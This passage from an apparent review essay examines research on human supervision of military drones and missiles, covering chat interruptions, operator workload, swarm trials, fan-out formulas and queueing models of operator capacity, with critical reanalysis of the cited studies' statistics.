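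*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a study with 42 Navy participants. Their main task was to monitor missiles in flight and redirect them when necessary, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors. One screen showed a map of missiles and targets, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed a table of the missiles available for redirection and a chat box. Participants controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every four minutes or every two.

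Participants received three types of message in the chat box. *Information messages* contained non-critical news from people or software. *Health and status messages* from the missiles gave their position and condition. *Action messages* were instructions to do something or to send information to a superior. The test questions were action messages, such as how many targets had been destroyed or which missile could reach a particular target soonest. The time a participant took to answer measured workload, and the correctness of the answer measured situation awareness.

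As expected, response time indicated a higher workload when participants were redirecting missiles than when they were only monitoring, and when scenarios were more complex or involved more missiles. Situation-awareness scores did not differ significantly between workload levels. Cummings thought the questions might have been too insensitive, or that chat itself had made some participants lose awareness of the situation. In the later chapter with Mitchell and Sheridan, Cummings reports that awareness did get worse with 16 missiles. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "workload levels" in the first refers only to the pace of new targets.

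Cummings had not expected many participants to fixate on the chat. The experimenters had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that answering queries was their least important task. Many still answered every query before turning to an urgent retargeting problem.

To see whether answering messages during a retargeting problem hurt performance, Cummings labelled participants "chatty" if they were still answering an action message ten seconds after the retargeting alert. Being chatty correlated with a lower overall performance score (r = −0.292, p = 0.008) and still predicted lower scores in a regression that included the experiment's main variables (β = −0.218, p = 0.015). Cummings warned that the analysis was exploratory, because it was not part of the planned design, and that correlation does not establish causation.

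The correlation of −0.292 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores. The p-value of 0.008 also looks too small for 42 people, since a correlation of that size would give a p of about 0.06. It fits 82 observations, which is the number of test sessions shown in a chart in the later chapter. The analysis therefore probably counted two sessions from most participants as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

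The performance score depended partly on decision time, so someone who spent the first ten seconds of a retargeting problem on chat would tend to score lower even if their decision was just as good. That delay may matter when a missile is running out of fuel, but the correlation does not show that chat led people to choose worse missiles. People who were struggling with the missiles may also have turned to chat because the questions were easier.

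The fixation itself does not depend on these statistics, and I would not blame it on carelessness alone.

The queries were requests for information on behalf of a superior, and people in the Navy learn to answer superiors promptly. Many years of this habit may have made the instructions harder to follow.

### When the probe changes the result

A quick reply to a secondary task is normally taken as a sign of low workload, but in the Tomahawk experiment it could also mean that the participant had left an urgent missile problem waiting to answer a chat message. Reply times would then make workload look lowest for the participants who most neglected the missiles. Discarding their replies would not solve the problem, because participants fixated on chat in the urgent situations that an experimenter most wants to measure.

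Cummings compared people who fixated on chat with people who did not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. A better design would add sessions without chat to measure how much chat reduces performance.

Spoken questions can cause the same problem as text messages. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) studied pilots supervising delivery drones, who answered spoken questions about their workload and situation awareness during the trials. The researchers predicted workload with IMPRINT Pro, the modelling tool that supplied the "true" values in the speech study by Fortune and colleagues. Predicted workload exceeded the model's overload threshold of 60 in every condition, and the researchers' questions were the main source of the predicted hearing and speech load.

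Chat is still a useful test task because real operators have to handle it too. If it distracts them in a simulator, it may well distract them at sea, and a neutral tapping task would not show this.

### What an interruption costs

Cummings explains the danger of chat by contrasting two ways of paying attention. Someone who concentrates on a task becomes less sensitive to outside events, while someone who is watching for alerts expects to be distracted. A supervisor has to do both. Switching between tasks makes people slower and less accurate, and research by Gopher and colleagues, which Cummings cites, found that performance suffered even when people only reconsidered whether to switch. Glancing at a message and deciding to ignore it therefore also hurts an operator's performance.

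The worst consequence of an interrupting message may be that the operator forgets a step. In 1987 air traffic control gave a Northwest Airlines crew an updated clearance while they were partway through a checklist. The crew forgot to finish the checklist and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and the crash killed 154 passengers and crew.

The timing of a message affects how much harm it does. Cummings draws on a model by Donald Norman in which people set a goal, plan an action, carry it out and then evaluate the result. Interruptions do the most harm during planning and evaluation. They do the least between evaluating one result and forming the next goal, which Bailey and colleagues confirmed in experiments with computer tasks. The best time to message a missile controller would be while the missiles are flying as planned and there is nothing to decide.

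The evidence is mixed on whether relevant messages do less harm. Cummings cites an experiment by Czerwinski and colleagues in which messages related to the current task were less disruptive than unrelated ones. But *Collaborative Technologies and their Effect on Operator Workload in BMC2 Domains* (Duley, Flynn and colleagues, 2007) describes another experiment by the same group in which people took longer to deal with relevant messages and longer to get back to work afterwards. Perhaps people think harder about a message that bears on what they are doing, which could be worth the extra time.

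Duley and colleagues also ran their own experiment, for the US Air Force. Twenty-six students commanded simulated fighters, a refuelling tanker and a base under attack. From time to time they were alerted to copy either one or three sets of map coordinates into a chat window. Nineteen of them produced usable message data.

These students mostly did what Cummings had wanted the Navy participants to do. They took an average of 6.5 seconds to acknowledge an alert in the easy scenario and 15.3 seconds in the difficult one, which had more enemies. (One sentence in the results reverses these figures, but the reported averages and the discussion support this order.) The time from opening a message to sending the response did not differ significantly between scenarios, so Duley and colleagues concluded that people waited for a gap in the fighting before opening a message and then finished it without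 switching between tasks.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Three-coordinate messages took an average of about 20 seconds to send in the easy scenario and 36 in the difficult one. With so few people and such variable times, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Longer messages did not significantly reduce performance on the main task either, but the analysis covered 15 performance measures with data from only 22 people. Every condition also included messages, so the experiment could not show how messaging itself affected performance.

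Software could hold messages back until a better moment, and Czerwinski and colleagues found that doing so reduced disruption. But a computer cannot easily tell what stage a person's thinking has reached. An operator who has not touched the controls for 20 seconds may be idle or may be working out a difficult plan. Holding messages back can also leave the operator less informed. Cummings imagines two ships exchanging messages about minor weapon faults, which software might hide from a controller on a third ship because they seem irrelevant. If the third ship's system then failed and one of the others had to take over its missiles, the controller would not know about the faults.

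A gentler approach is to make messages easier to find later. The Johns Hopkins experiment tried three aids: a separate list of messages addressed to the user, links from a message to the object it mentioned on the map, and a single window for all chat rooms. Each improved performance on at least one type of task, but not necessarily on every type.

A chat message may sit unread, and the sender cannot tell whether the other person is busy, has missed it or has lost the connection. On the radio, a speaker can ask for an acknowledgement and notice when none comes. Ockerman and colleagues note that teammates often notice only silence when a distant colleague is overloaded, so they do not know to take over some of the work. They may even resend the message, giving the overloaded person more to read.

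### Text or voice

Multiple resource theory suggests that whether voice or text is the better channel depends on what else the operator is doing. Hollands, Spivak and Kramkowski (2019) tested this in *Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers*. Soldiers in a tactical scenario received messages at a fast or slow rate, by voice or as text, and periodically sent situation reports to their headquarters. The researchers scored these reports for situation awareness and measured workload with NASA-TLX and a *detection response task*, in which a person responds to a simple, recurring signal.

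Fast messages made the soldiers slower and less accurate at detecting the signal, raised several of their workload ratings, and lowered their situation awareness. Text led to slower detection and poorer awareness than voice. Speed had about the same effect in both channels.

*Using an Auditory Detection Response Task*, a follow-up, made the signal a sound. This time spoken messages, rather than text, appeared to cause the higher workload, probably because the sound competed with the speech. The detection results therefore depend partly on the signal and cannot show whether text or voice is more demanding overall. The finding on situation awareness is firmer, since awareness was better with spoken messages in both experiments, and worse with fast ones.

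Text can still help when an operator already has too much to listen to. ECN (2013) reported on experiments in a mock-up of a military vehicle, where people heard several messages at once through a headset and loudspeakers, sometimes over vehicle noise and background conversations. The researchers found that supplementing speech with instant messages helped. A commander might reasonably use voice for most messages and switch to text when the radio is crowded or when details such as coordinates need to be exact.

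### Software as a crew member

In the experiments described so far, people handled messages alongside some other job. Drone crews also use messages to do their main job together. Nancy Cooke and colleagues have studied this for years with a simulated ground control station in which three operators fly one drone and photograph targets. The operators have to coordinate over headsets or by text chat, according to Cooke's slides on the project. For example, the person flying the drone needs to know the speed and altitude limits at each point on the route, and a photograph may fail if that information comes late.

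The synthetic teammate project, which included US Air Force researchers, set out to replace one of the three crew members with software. *Synthetic Teammate Communication and Coordination With Humans* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that took the role of air vehicle operator, the crew member who flies the drone. The researchers based it on ACT-R, a general computer model of how people remember, decide and act. The agent exchanged text messages with two human crew members, so it had to interpret their messages, request missing information and send information at the right time.

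People in all-human crews often leave out a restriction that doesn't matter, or spread several restrictions over several messages. A human colleague can usually cope, but an agent with limited language may wait for information nobody intends to send. Good flying would not make up for that failure, so Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2016) examined how the teams worked together as well as how they performed in *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams*.

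People's attitudes toward software teammates caused a separate problem. In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) first compared crews who communicated by text with earlier crews who had spoken, and attributed the differences in performance and coordination mainly to the lag in chat. They then ran an experiment in which the third crew member was always a person. Some participants were told that this person was in another location, and others that the teammate was a software agent. In preliminary observations, people tended to ignore the supposed agent and sent it terse messages.

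These were early impressions, but they matter for any team that includes software. An operator may read a drone's correct and timely warning late because it came from a machine. Participants in this experiment gave too little attention to a teammate they believed was software, whereas the problem in the Tomahawk experiment was too much attention to questions asked on behalf of a superior. Experimenters who measure response times should therefore report who or what participants thought was writing to them.

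The project's final report, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), covers work from 2011 to 2016, before modern language models. Current models can interpret loosely written messages far better than an agent of that period could. But better language skills alone do not ensure that an agent sends information when a busy colleague needs it, or that the colleague reads it.

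### Language models for messages and reports

According to Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, the most direct military uses of language models are summarising and drafting text. They asked Microsoft's Copilot about possible applications, critically assessed its answers, and then examined which applications could be built with Microsoft's commercial cloud services. They judged feasibility and did not measure whether operators worked better. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom has already tested training simulations based on language models and tools that combine intelligence from several sources.

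Participants in a US Army study of communication between soldiers and machines preferred condensed text but also valued having more than one format available, according to a summary in Mobility Engineering. A summary of six chat rooms could save a naval officer a great deal of reading, but it could also leave out the one message about a faulty launcher, and the officer would have no obvious reason to look for it.

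In September 2026, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch published a pilot study on air operations that shows that the evidence on workload is still at an early stage. They built an assistant for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures and write reports on them. The analysts have to compare what they see with a technical manual. Security rules keep their computers off the internet, so the assistant runs entirely on a local machine.

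When an analyst asks a question, the software first finds the 20 passages in its documents that look most relevant. A second model compares each passage with the question more carefully and keeps at most five. The language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites its sources so the analyst can check them.

In the first of the study's two parts, four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test with access to the manual. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, and they took between 15 and 42 minutes, averaging 26.5. The assistant took 7.1 minutes and scored 8, equal to the lowest of the four analysts' scores, although Dantas and colleagues write that it matched the human score.

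The assistant took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. It took 20.3 minutes, with the same score, when it also had to justify its answers, which the researchers consider essential for auditing them. That is slower than the fastest analyst, and it excludes the time a person would need to read the justifications. The test ran on a laptop with small open models, the best of which dates from 2024, so it shows what fairly modest equipment can do offline but is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

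In the second part, the same analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and then filled in the raw NASA-TLX on a seven-point scale. They rated mental demand at 6.0 and effort at 5.0, with an overall score of 4.2. Dantas and colleagues say the assistant is "positioned to directly reduce" this demand, but none of the analysts used it, so the ratings show only that these four people found the manual task demanding.

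The researchers plan to have the same analysts write reports with the assistant and rate their workload again. Ratings alone would not show whether the assistant helps, because an analyst who accepted every answer unchecked would probably report a very low workload. The time spent checking sources and the number of errors left in the finished report would show whether the assistant had reduced the work needed or the analysts had left some of it undone. For software that summarises chat, experimenters could plant a few critical messages among hundreds of routine ones and record how many the operator acts on, and how quickly, with and without the summary.

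## How many vehicles one person can supervise

The usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise starts from two measurements. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator takes to restore its performance, which includes understanding the problem, choosing a solution and sending the instruction.

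Suppose a drone can search for 10 minutes before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes the operator one minute. After instructing the first drone, the operator has 10 minutes to spare, which is enough to instruct ten more drones before the first needs help again. The limit is therefore 11 drones. In general,

FO = NT/IT + 1,

where FO is the *fan-out*, the estimated upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the formula for robots on the ground, but it works the same way for aircraft or boats.

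Either doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the limit to 21 drones. This is why people hope that better autonomy and simpler controls will let one person direct many more machines. The calculation holds only if the operator notices every problem immediately and never has two at the same time.

### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention (WT):

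FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed that this one needs help. If each drone in the example waits two minutes, the limit falls from 11 drones to about 4 (10/(1 + 2) + 1).

The split between queueing and failure to notice matters because the two have different remedies. Faster controls shorten the queue but do little for an operator who is looking at the wrong drone. If 30 seconds of the two minutes is queueing and 90 seconds is failure to notice, eliminating the queue would raise the limit only to 5, while eliminating the failures to notice would raise it to between 7 and 8.

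The correction is rough, partly because the operator works on other drones while one waits, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. Each drone's waiting time also usually grows with the number of drones, so a figure measured with four is strictly valid only for four. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control. Even that limit may be too high, since they cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

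### Four aircraft against air defences

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. Nine were officer trainees or serving officers, and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones in service. The drones started with planned routes and targets. Participants had to redirect them around new threats, adjust the drones' schedules and, in most versions of the system, arm and fire their weapons. As in the Tomahawk experiment, participants also answered chat questions from a simulated superior.

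Each participant used one of four versions:

- *manual*, a text table of targets, arrival times and next actions;
- *passive*, the same information as a coloured timeline;
- *active*, the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for moving a target's deadline;
- *superactive*, the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant had 30 seconds to veto.

Under *management by exception*, the operator has only a veto, as at level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

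Cummings and Mitchell then put the data from the busier session into both formulas. Counting the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the version, with the smallest drop in the superactive version. Automatic firing saved participants some work, but they still had to notice when a drone's route crossed a new threat or when it was going to miss a deadline.

Failure to notice caused the most delay, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. It accounted for 63% of the total delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

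An operator who knows that another job is waiting moves on to it after finishing the current one, which ends the delay. If the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs attention, the delay has no such limit. A drone that has missed its cue to fire, for example, may circle until the operator happens to look at it. High workload makes such lapses more likely because the operator has less attention left for checking the other drones. Boredom can have the same effect when there is little to do.

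The size of the effect is less certain than its importance. The researchers recorded a failure to notice when a drone had a problem and the participant was idle. They judged idleness from mouse clicks and cursor movements, so participants may have spent some of the 264 seconds thinking.

The active version's warnings were meant to help people avoid overload, but participants fixated on them and kept trying to perfect the schedule for all four drones. In the busier session, they left drones waiting in the queue about as long as people with the plain text table did. The corrected formula suggested that they could not effectively control even four drones.

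With only three people per version, the ranking of the versions is weak evidence. The versions did not differ significantly overall in the time lost through failure to notice (p = 0.144), whereas the busier session had a clear effect (p = 0.001). Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the figures of 36% and 67% are differences between two calculations, and the experiment did not show anyone's performance collapsing at the predicted limit.

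Fan-out also does not account for mistakes. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on the experiment, found that management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but drones destroyed more friendly targets under it. A drone that attacks the wrong target because nobody vetoed the attack has not waited for the operator. The formula would count it as needing no attention, so the automation would appear to have raised the operator's capacity.

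### Different vehicles and changing conditions

The fan-out formula assumes that the vehicles are identical. For a mixed team, we can add up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle needs, which is IT/(NT + IT). The search drone in the first example needs one minute in every 11, or about 9%. Suppose a strike drone needs two minutes of attention after every four minutes alone, or 33%. Two strike drones and three search drones would then take up 94% of the operator's time, and a fourth search drone would push the total over 100%. The operator could therefore supervise five vehicles in this mix, compared with 11 if all were search drones or three if all were strike drones.

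The assumption that vehicles are independent is harder to correct. If four drones must attack together and one waits two minutes for an instruction, the other three lose two minutes as well. Drones that fly together are also likely to meet the same threat or lose the same radio link, so their problems will tend to arrive in bunches, while the formula treats them as evenly spaced.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether the formulas could predict the best team size. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a sensor image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected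 minus robots lost.

Operators collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not beyond that. They lost clearly more robots with teams of six or eight than with teams of two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

The original formula's estimate of the limit rose almost in a straight line with the number of robots people were already controlling, and was in the right range only when the data came from teams of six or eight robots. This happened because neglect time grew with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore depended heavily on how busy the operator was, although it was supposed to be a property of the robot.

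The corrected formula gave steadier estimates because longer waits offset the longer neglect times, but the estimates were too low. None of the four methods Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted the best team size. This is a serious problem for a planner who wants to test people with two drones and calculate whether they could manage eight.

The best team size also depended on the scoring. Losing a robot subtracted as many points as collecting an object added, and the researchers point out that a different ratio would change the best size. A commander might sensibly accept the extra losses that come with eight vehicles if they were cheap, expendable drones, but not if they were expensive aircraft.

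In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo question whether a force should try to maximise the number of vehicles per person. They had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs, directing simulated robots to find bombs and, in a harder version, mines as well. Every 30 seconds, the researchers counted how many robots each person was actively controlling. In the bombs-only version, the average was 3.47 for people working alone and 2.19 for each member of a pair.

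The researchers write that performance did not decline with this lower fan-out, but this is true only of the pair's combined performance. In the harder version, a person working alone cleared an average of 28 mines and a pair cleared 30.5, so the second person added very little. The researchers think that the mines near the buildings were easy to find and soon ran out. The second person did give the team spare capacity. Each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported 36% less mental activity. That capacity would be very useful if something unexpected happened during a mission, but of little use in a quiet one.

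The number of vehicles also changes during real missions. In the swarm study by Hunt and colleagues, several participants described sudden increases in the number of drones as stressful or disorienting. The researchers consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all purposes, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

### Commanding groups

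Operators can direct more vehicles than the formula allows if the vehicles are grouped into swarms. When one instruction goes to a whole group, neglect time and interaction time apply to the group, so the number of vehicles in it hardly matters. An operator who can handle four groups could in principle direct 100 drones in groups of 25. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show where the robots should spread out. The system sends the drawing to every robot, so the user makes the same gesture for a few robots as for many.

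Group commands let one person supervise many vehicles as long as few of them need individual help. If each of 100 drones has a problem every five hours, and each problem takes the operator one minute to fix, the operator spends a third of each hour fixing 20 problems. If each drone has a problem every hour, the operator has 100 minutes of work to do in 60 minutes, and group commands don't reduce that work.

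The best-known field test was part of OFFSET, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA sent swarms of small ground robots and drones into mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied their own team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The commander gave most instructions as *tactics*, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby to carry them out. The robots planned their own routes, and the drones flew back when they needed new batteries. On one shift, a prepared plan with eight tactics sent out dozens of vehicles within minutes.

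Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and they showed that one person can direct a very large group in a real place, with wind, power lines and failing radios. But in the shifts they studied, no commander working alone deployed 100 physical vehicles. On the shift with the eight-tactic plan, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Both figures count vehicles deployed over a period, not vehicles active at once. Another shift was supposed to start with 118 physical vehicles, but the network kept failing and the team used simulated vehicles for part of the time. The largest physical swarm, of 140 vehicles, had two commanders.

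The researchers estimated workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3.1%, were above the overload threshold (the paper gives 3.2%). But the share was 16% during those first 35 minutes, when the team was showing the swarm to important visitors.

These estimates also lack a measurement of visual workload. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Watching the display was central to the commander's job, but this fixed average could not rise when the display became crowded. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around its average. Other errors probably pushed the estimates up, since stress seems to have made physical workload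 look higher than it was. The 3.1% is therefore weak evidence of how close the commanders came to their limits.

The commanders' own accounts are more informative. One felt "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles and the commander had to pick them individually. The software was mixing real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. On another occasion the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander said, "We were flying blind." The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came during network trouble, when the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. Equipment failures and the loss of group control seem to have mattered more than the size of the swarm.

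Both commanders had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Other team members monitored safety, changed batteries, ran the software that assigned vehicles and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones that simulated enemies had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its work into five roles. Its swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan, while a separate operator commanded the swarm directly. A third role was to look after the health of the swarm. The number of vehicles per commander is therefore much higher than the number per person needed to keep them working.

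### One operator, many drones

Recent military trials have mostly involved far smaller numbers. In January 2025, a Swedish demonstration video showed ten quadcopters sending images to ground operators (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). In a US test with live munitions, one soldier supervised three small drones as they attacked separate targets at the same time (Chip.pl, 2026, *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii*). The soldier gave general orders, and software on the drones coordinated the attack. In June 2026, British, American and Australian troops flew up to six drones at once on Salisbury Plain (Mediafax, *Noul război*). By September, the British Army had spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight, according to Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory.

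Companies advertise higher numbers of vehicles per operator. After a US Navy exercise in June, Swarm Aero's chief executive described a single operator commanding "dozens" of different craft (Swarm Aero, 2026). The company's list of results includes seven "unique platforms", dozens of sensors and three hits from three live shots, but no figures for the operator's workload, delays or errors.

These trials show that the technology can connect one person to several drones and carry out that person's orders, but not how many drones the person could handle. The operator may have almost nothing to do in a short demonstration. If a drone can fly for ten minutes without help and the attack takes five, one person could launch 50 of them and appear to be supervising them all. The operator's capacity is tested only when the drones need decisions, and an organiser who wants a successful demonstration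 has good reason to keep such moments rare.

A successful trial with eight drones doesn't show whether the same operator would have done better with four or just as well with 16. To find out, a researcher has to vary the number of drones until performance stops improving, as Crandall and Cummings did. A trial can also look successful because neither the operator nor the observers noticed a failure, such as a drone's camera no longer working.

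*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring capacity. Six professional drone pilots supervised simulated fleets of up to 15 drones inspecting buildings, using a mixed-reality model similar to the OFFSET commanders' table. A pilot could fly one drone by hand while the others continued on their own, avoided one another and returned home if necessary. The researchers tested the pilots' situation awareness as the fleets grew. Pilots maintained it with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts.

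That change might be acceptable for inspecting buildings, where the drones can detect most of their own problems. It is riskier in a fight, because an operator who waits for alerts depends on the drones to detect every important problem, including ones their designers did not foresee. The range of 5 to 10 comes from only six pilots in a stable, carefully planned environment, so it is a reasonable starting point for further tests but should not be used to decide how many drones a soldier gets.

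A test of how many drones one soldier can supervise would give the same trained soldiers the same mission with different numbers of drones. The experimenters would introduce faults and threats at unpredictable times, including some that set off no alert. They would record how long the soldiers took to notice each problem, what went wrong in the meantime, and how many other people helped. They might find, for example, that one soldier can supervise eight drones with two support staff when an unexpected problem occurs every two minutes. A commander could then compare those conditions with the mission at hand.

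## The operator as a queue that slows under load

The fan-out formulas need measured waiting times, which change whenever the number of vehicles changes. Queueing theory lets analysts calculate the waits instead, from how often tasks arrive and how long each takes. Siew (2011), in *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues*, traces the theory to the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who published on telephone traffic in 1909 and wanted to know how many operators an exchange needed.

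For someone supervising drones, the *arrivals* are incoming requests, alerts and decisions. The *service time* is how long the operator spends on a task after starting it, and the *backlog* is the number of tasks waiting. *Utilisation* is the share of time the operator is busy, from 0 to 1. As long as the operator keeps up, it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time, so one request a minute at 30 seconds each gives a utilisation of 0.5. Cummings and Mitchell point out that utilisation resembles a quantity from the fan-out formula, interaction time as a share of the whole mission.

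Arrivals need careful counting because one event can create several tasks. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy simulation in which one operator defends an oil platform with uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. An unknown contact that turns out to be hostile adds four tasks to the operator's queue, one after another. The operator sends a boat to the contact, later judges from a picture whether it is hostile, then sends an underwater vehicle and, once that arrives, orders the attack.

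### Why waits grow before the operator is fully busy

If requests arrived exactly every 60 seconds and each took exactly 59 seconds to handle, no request would ever wait. But real requests arrive irregularly. Three may come within ten seconds after two quiet minutes, and the operator can't use the quiet minutes to work on requests that haven't arrived. The busier the operator is, the less spare time there is to clear the backlog afterwards.

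In the simplest model with random arrivals and random service times, the average wait before the operator starts a task is

wait = S × u/(1 − u),

where S is the average service time and u is utilisation. For tasks that take 30 seconds on average, the waits are:

| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 seconds |
| 0.70 | 70 seconds |
| 0.80 | 2 minutes |
| 0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 9.5 minutes |

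Raising the operator's utilization from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 40 seconds to the average wait, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds five minutes. At 1, the wait has no stable average because the backlog keeps growing as long as tasks keep coming.

Kingman's equation, a standard approximation from 1961, multiplies this wait by a measure of how irregular the arrivals and service times are. The measure is 1 for the waits in the table and 0 if nothing varies. Spacing requests more evenly therefore shortens waits even if the operator does just as much work.

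### The 70% threshold

Researchers on supervisory control often cite 70% utilisation as the point beyond which performance falls. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) mentions three studies behind the figure. In 1978 Schmidt found in air traffic control simulations that delays climbed rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and colleagues found the effect again in 2010 in people controlling several drones with planning software.

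Schmidt's result is partly arithmetic. In the formula above, the average wait grows by about 60% between 65% and 75% utilisation, even for a machine that never tires. The formula has no threshold at 70%, and the wait climbs even faster at higher utilisation. The missile and drone experiments are better evidence about people because they found that performance fell, but they are not fully independent, since Cummings worked on both. Seventy per cent seems a sensible planning figure for similar tasks, though there is little reason to think it applies to every job.

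Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students worked in continuous spells, each after a break of about 8 to 30 seconds. Each break and the spell after it together averaged 90% utilisation. Measured from the start of the break, utilisation was as low as 33% early in a spell and reached 90% by the end. The chance of an error rose with utilisation, from about 28% to 36% on the researchers' fitted line. They saw a linear relationship, with no threshold.

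They also found no sign that one spell affected errors in the next, and concluded that the effects of utilisation do not build up. The experiment was a weak test of that, because every spell ended at the same 90%, which left little difference to carry over. Within each spell, utilisation also rose in step with the time since the last break, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### A queue with a memory

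In an ordinary queue, the service time does not depend on how hard the operator has been working. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, drop that assumption. They describe the operator by a single number, x, which measures recent busyness from 0 to 1 and changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ.

Here b is 1 while the operator is busy and 0 while idle, and τ sets how long past work continues to matter. During work, x rises towards 1, and during rest it falls towards 0. With a τ of five minutes, an operator who starts at 0.5 and works continuously for five minutes reaches 0.82. Five minutes of rest then bring x down to 0.30. Recent busyness is therefore utilisation weighted towards the last few minutes. Engineers use much the same equation for the temperature of a radio transmitter, which heats up in use and cools when idle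 (Jog, La and colleagues, 2019, *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*).

The service time S(x) depends on the value of x when the operator starts the task. Savla and Frazzoli have a U-shaped curve in mind. The operator is slow at low x for lack of alertness, fastest somewhere in the middle, and slow again at high x from overwork.

Savla and Frazzoli then add a switch that controls when the operator gets the next task. The switch cannot interrupt or discard a task. All tasks are identical, arrive at even intervals and wait in a queue. They ask how fast tasks can arrive before the backlog grows without limit.

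They proved that the simple rule of releasing a task only when x is at or below a certain threshold achieves the highest possible rate. The rule keeps the backlog bounded up to that rate, whatever the operator's starting state, and no rule can do so above it. The theorem requires service times to rise steeply enough at high x, since otherwise resting would take more time than it saved.

The proof starts from a single cycle, in which the operator begins a task at some value of x, finishes it, and rests until x returns to that value. The threshold is the starting value that gives the shortest cycle. Savla and Frazzoli show that any longer schedule that ends at its starting x splits into single-task cycles, so one with a hundred tasks takes at least as long as a hundred of the shortest cycles. When there is a backlog, the threshold rule settles into repeating the shortest cycle, so no other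 rule can be faster in the long run.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that S(x) = 20 + 100(x − 0.5)² seconds and that τ is much longer than a task. These invented numbers describe an operator who takes 20 seconds per task at x = 0.5 and 45 seconds at x = 0 or x = 1.

Because τ is long, x drifts towards the share of time the operator is currently busy. With one task every 40 seconds, that share is S(x)/40, so x stays constant only where S(x) = 40x. This happens at two balance points:

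- at x = 0.5, each task takes 20 seconds and the operator is busy half the time;
- at x = 0.9, each task takes 36 seconds and the operator is busy 90% of the time.

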